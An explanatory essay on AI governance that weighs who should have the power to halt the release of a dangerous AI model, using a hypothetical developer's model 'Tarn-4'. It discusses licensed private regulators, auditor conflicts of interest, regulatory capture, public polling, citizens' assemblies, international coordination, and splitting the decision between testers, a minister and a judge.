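Engineers at Tarn, the imaginary developer, would be the first to know that Tarn-4's filter was weak, and they could switch the model off without a hearing. But Tarn would lose sales by delaying the release, which gives its managers a reason not to wait. An expert agency wouldn't have that financial motive, and after testing models from ten developers it could tell whether Tarn's filter was unusually weak. Its main difficulty would be hiring, because AI companies can pay the same experts far more.

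A minister can act the same day, as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did in June 2026. But politicians have donors and enemies among the AI companies. Moving the power to an agency may change little if the president can dismiss the agency's head.

Judges are harder to pressure, but they cannot start a case. A legislature is better at writing general rules than at judging a single model, but it can limit how long anyone else holds the power to stop a release. In *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, Representative Lori Trahan told Hendrix (2026) that she wanted the override of state laws in her June draft to expire as a "forcing function," so that Congress would have to review it. An emergency power over AI models could expire for the same reason.

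### Private regulators with a government license

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) propose that developers buy regulation from private companies that the government licenses. They argue that governments can't write technical rules fast enough, and that the industry bodies now writing them instead have no democratic authority to settle questions of values. Most of the experts who write standards for the International Organization for Standardization work for companies that will adopt them. Hadfield and Clark had to pay about $2,500 to read 14 of the organization's AI standards.

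For biological weapons, their system would work like this:

1. The government sets a date by which every frontier developer must hire a licensed testing company.
2. A government expert group decides what testers must show to get a license. They might need to give high confidence that skilled attackers can't use a model to get closer to making a weapon.
3. Licensed testers compete for clients. A developer can choose among them and switch.
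4. The government checks the testers' results and can suspend or revoke a license.

Unlike the verifiers in the FRONTIER Act, private regulators could also impose requirements and collect fines. They would compete on cost and efficiency, while the license would guarantee a minimum quality. Officials might then have to watch five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies.

The plan suits self-driving cars, because officials can compare regulators by counting their clients' crashes, but catastrophes are too rare to compare regulators this way. Suppose one regulator's clients together run a 1 percent risk of catastrophe each year and another's run a 0.1 percent risk. After ten years, the careless regulator would still have a 90 percent chance of a clean record, against 99 percent for the careful one. Officials would have to test the regulators directly, perhaps by checking whether each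 one can find a weakness planted in a model.

Hadfield and Clark also accept that competition between regulators could fail if only two or three companies build a particular kind of AI. Frontier AI is close to that point. Six companies signed the White House accord in September 2026. If five regulators divided those companies as evenly as possible, four of the regulators would each have only one client, and a strong reason not to upset it.

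### When the company under test pays

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to judge the securities they sold, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. Hadfield and Clark point out that the agencies were shielded from liability and had no formal government oversight. Anthropic's draft bill could create a similar conflict of interest, because AI companies might pay the evaluators, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*.

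*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends public registers of conflicts of interest, limits on selling other services to an audited company, and a waiting period before staff move between auditor and client. It also notes that many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies that build it. An auditor who owns many shares in Tarn could lose money by reporting the leaky filter.

These measures leave the developer free to choose its auditor. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a stronger remedy in a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. The researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors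 were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution.

Assigning assessors at random would suit AI too, although a tester can recheck a smoke reading more easily than a judgment about a model. Random assignment would remove much of the competition that Hadfield and Clark rely on to produce better tests, but the government could pay assessors extra for finding weaknesses that others missed.

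### How companies influence their regulators

Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry." *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes AI as especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know much more about it than officials do, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

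Companies can capture a regulator without bribing anyone. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee compared almost 1,700 public comments with the final versions of more than 30 US federal rules, and found that only comments from businesses influenced the rules. In 2024 Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about capture by AI companies. Fifteen described companies shaping which problems officials work on, 13 mentioned lobbying and other advocacy, and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. These interviews show what experts worry about, but not how often companies succeed.

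Other groups can capture an agency too. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that AI threatens the incomes of lawyers, health care providers, media companies and many others. If Tarn-4 could do much of a lawyer's work, lawyers might press an agency to block it and claim that their concern was safety.

A company may write good rules for itself, because its engineers know where models fail and a rule can be good even if the motive for it is selfish. Jack Clark, who proposed private regulators with Gillian Hadfield, co-founded Anthropic, which would have to hire such a regulator under their proposal. But they published the idea in December 2019, before Anthropic existed, and it would cost the company money.

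Omissions from a company's proposed rules can be hard to notice. In Vox's 2023 article *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute observed that OpenAI asked for rules on artificial general intelligence, or on models above some threshold, and that such rules would exempt everything it was already selling. Legislators could ask which of a company's current products its draft would restrict, and compare the draft with one from someone with different interests.

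### A power that others would want

A model whose release has been stopped is still useful to whoever has it. Suppose officials forbid Tarn to sell its model Tarn-4, but an intelligence agency goes on using it to break into computers. The ban keeps the model from terrorists, but also from journalists and opposition politicians, who might need it to defend themselves against government spying. This would help a president who wanted to stay in power illegally.

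A government can also exercise control from within a company. Hadfield and Clark note that Chinese law requires private companies to maintain a Communist Party organization, which gives the party and state a direct view of the technology the companies are developing.

Leaving the decision to developers concentrates power in another way. Tarn could keep its best model to itself, use it to design the next one, and offer early access only to companies it liked. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* complained in 2023 that a few chief executives had decided for everyone else that such AI should exist. In a May survey by CBS News (2026), 78 percent of Americans said that AI companies were encouraging AI's use to "give themselves more power," though 71 percent also said that the companies were trying to make scientific and medical advances.

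A halt that covered sales, internal use and government use would leave nobody with a private advantage. It would need an exception for people repairing the model, and someone outside both Tarn and the government would have to check that they did nothing else with it.

### Asking the public

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing AI that far surpasses people. The ban would last until there was both broad scientific consensus that developers could build such AI safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in." The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

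The requirement for public support follows from the argument about consent, because scientists can estimate a risk but have no authority to accept it for everyone else. The statement does not specify whose support would count or how to measure it. A poll, a referendum and a vote in Congress could easily produce different results.

For Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), pollsters questioned 2,000 American adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025. Sixty-four percent wanted no superhuman AI until somebody had proved it safe and controllable, or wanted none ever. The institute campaigns for a ban, but pollsters without that interest have also found strong support for tighter control:

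- The Associated Press and the research center NORC asked US adults about the pace of AI development in September 2026. Sixty-four percent chose "too fast," 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control.
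- Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,320 adults, between June 16 and July 19, whether the government had done "too little," "too much" or about the right amount to regulate AI. Sixty-eight percent said too little and 8 percent too much. Majorities of both parties said too little. The figure had been 65 percent in February and March, but the difference could be chance.

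The November exit polls were mainly about data centers, the buildings that house AI computers. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters and that most voters thought AI did more harm than good. In one exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress.

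Opposing a data center is different from wanting an official to block a model. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65 percent opposed having a data center in their community. Asked why, 28 percent of respondents mentioned the environment and only 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI or its makers.

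Polls give little guidance on who should decide. In December 2025, a Fox News poll, reported in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, asked 1,001 registered voters who should oversee AI. The technology industry was chosen by 28 percent, state governments by 26, Congress by 24 and the president by 11. A few months later, Annenberg offered only two options, the federal government and the states. The federal government was chosen by 52 percent and the states by 15 percent, while a third were unsure. The different lists of options probably explain much of the difference in results.

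People can also want things that conflict. In a survey of 2,051 adults from September 16 to 18, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans wanted to slow AI down, but most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. Gallup found that 80 percent would keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly, but did not ask which rules. Legislators can learn from polls like these that voters want control, but not whether voters would let a Secretary of Commerce suspend a model for 45 days, or how many harmless models they would block to stop one dangerous one.

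A citizens' assembly can take on harder questions, because its randomly chosen members hear evidence and arguments for days before they vote. In Ireland in 2017, 64 percent of one assembly voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reason. The next year, 66 percent of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban, so the assembly was a good guide to what the public would accept. Belgium held a panel of 60 residents on AI in 2024, but it gave broad advice on European policy and did not write a rule for blocking the release of models.

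The Cambridge residents who reviewed gene research in 1976 came closer to that kind of decision, but they took months. An assembly could help set the level of acceptable risk in advance, but it could not judge Tarn-4 in the six weeks before its launch.

### People outside the deciding country

A farmer in Kenya would face the same pandemic as an American, but has no vote on the officials who would decide about Tarn-4. Kenya's government could forbid Tarn to sell the model there, but it could not keep out a virus that somebody made elsewhere using the model.

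Hadfield and Clark's system would give smaller countries a little more influence. The same private regulator could hold licenses in many countries, and each government would set its own goals. Kenya could save the cost of checking regulators itself by accepting only those the EU had already checked. Countries wouldn't need to agree on one worldwide rulebook. Hadfield and Clark recall that an attempt to agree on common rules for medical devices began in 1992 and failed after 20 years. But their system controls access to each country's market, so it wouldn't protect the farmer from a model released in a country with weak rules.

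That would require an agreement between governments, above all the United States and China. After President Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and what it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue," with another exchange due by November. Reuters reported that China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue." The channel could help one government warn the other about a runaway model, but the announcement gave neither a say in the other's releases.

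The United Nations has also offered only discussion and advice so far. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a regular dialogue among governments and a scientific panel of 40 experts, who summarize research but do not prescribe policy. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the Security Council on September 23, 2026. The Council can issue binding orders, but the United States and China can each veto them, so it could not stop an American or Chinese model against that country's wishes.

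An international body could more realistically establish facts. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites and reports what it finds, but it can't shut down a reactor. AI inspectors from several countries could test Tarn-4 and publish their conclusions, while leaving the decision about release to the American government. The farmer would still have no vote, but his government would at least know about the danger.

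### Splitting the decision in three

A legislature could split the decision between an agency, a minister and a judge. The agency would assign testers to find out what Tarn-4 can do, the minister could order a halt only if the testers found a serious danger, and the judge would hear any appeal from Tarn. A minister who disliked Tarn could not then supply the evidence for a halt, and testers who wanted future work from the industry would not have the final word.

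Suppose the testers, the minister and the judge each have an independent 10 percent chance of misjudging a model, and a lasting halt needs all three to agree. They would wrongly halt a harmless model once in a thousand times, compared with once in ten for a single decision-maker. But they would halt a dangerous model only 73 percent of the time, instead of 90 percent. In practice the minister and the judge would rely on the testers' evidence and often share their mistakes, so the reductions in both wrongful and justified halts would be smaller.

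Splitting the decision also protects developers from political abuse better than it protects the public from a captured official. A hostile government would have to mislead or pressure all three officials to keep a harmless model off the market, while Tarn would need to win over only one to escape a halt.

Requiring all three to agree also takes longer. If the testers needed a week, the minister two days and the judge three, a lasting halt would take 12 days, and Tarn could publish the weights on the first day. The law could require Tarn to submit the model for testing before release, and impose an automatic five-day pause if the testers found serious danger, while the minister and the judge considered the finding. The testers would still wrongly delay one harmless model in ten, but only by five days unless the minister and the judge both agreed with them.
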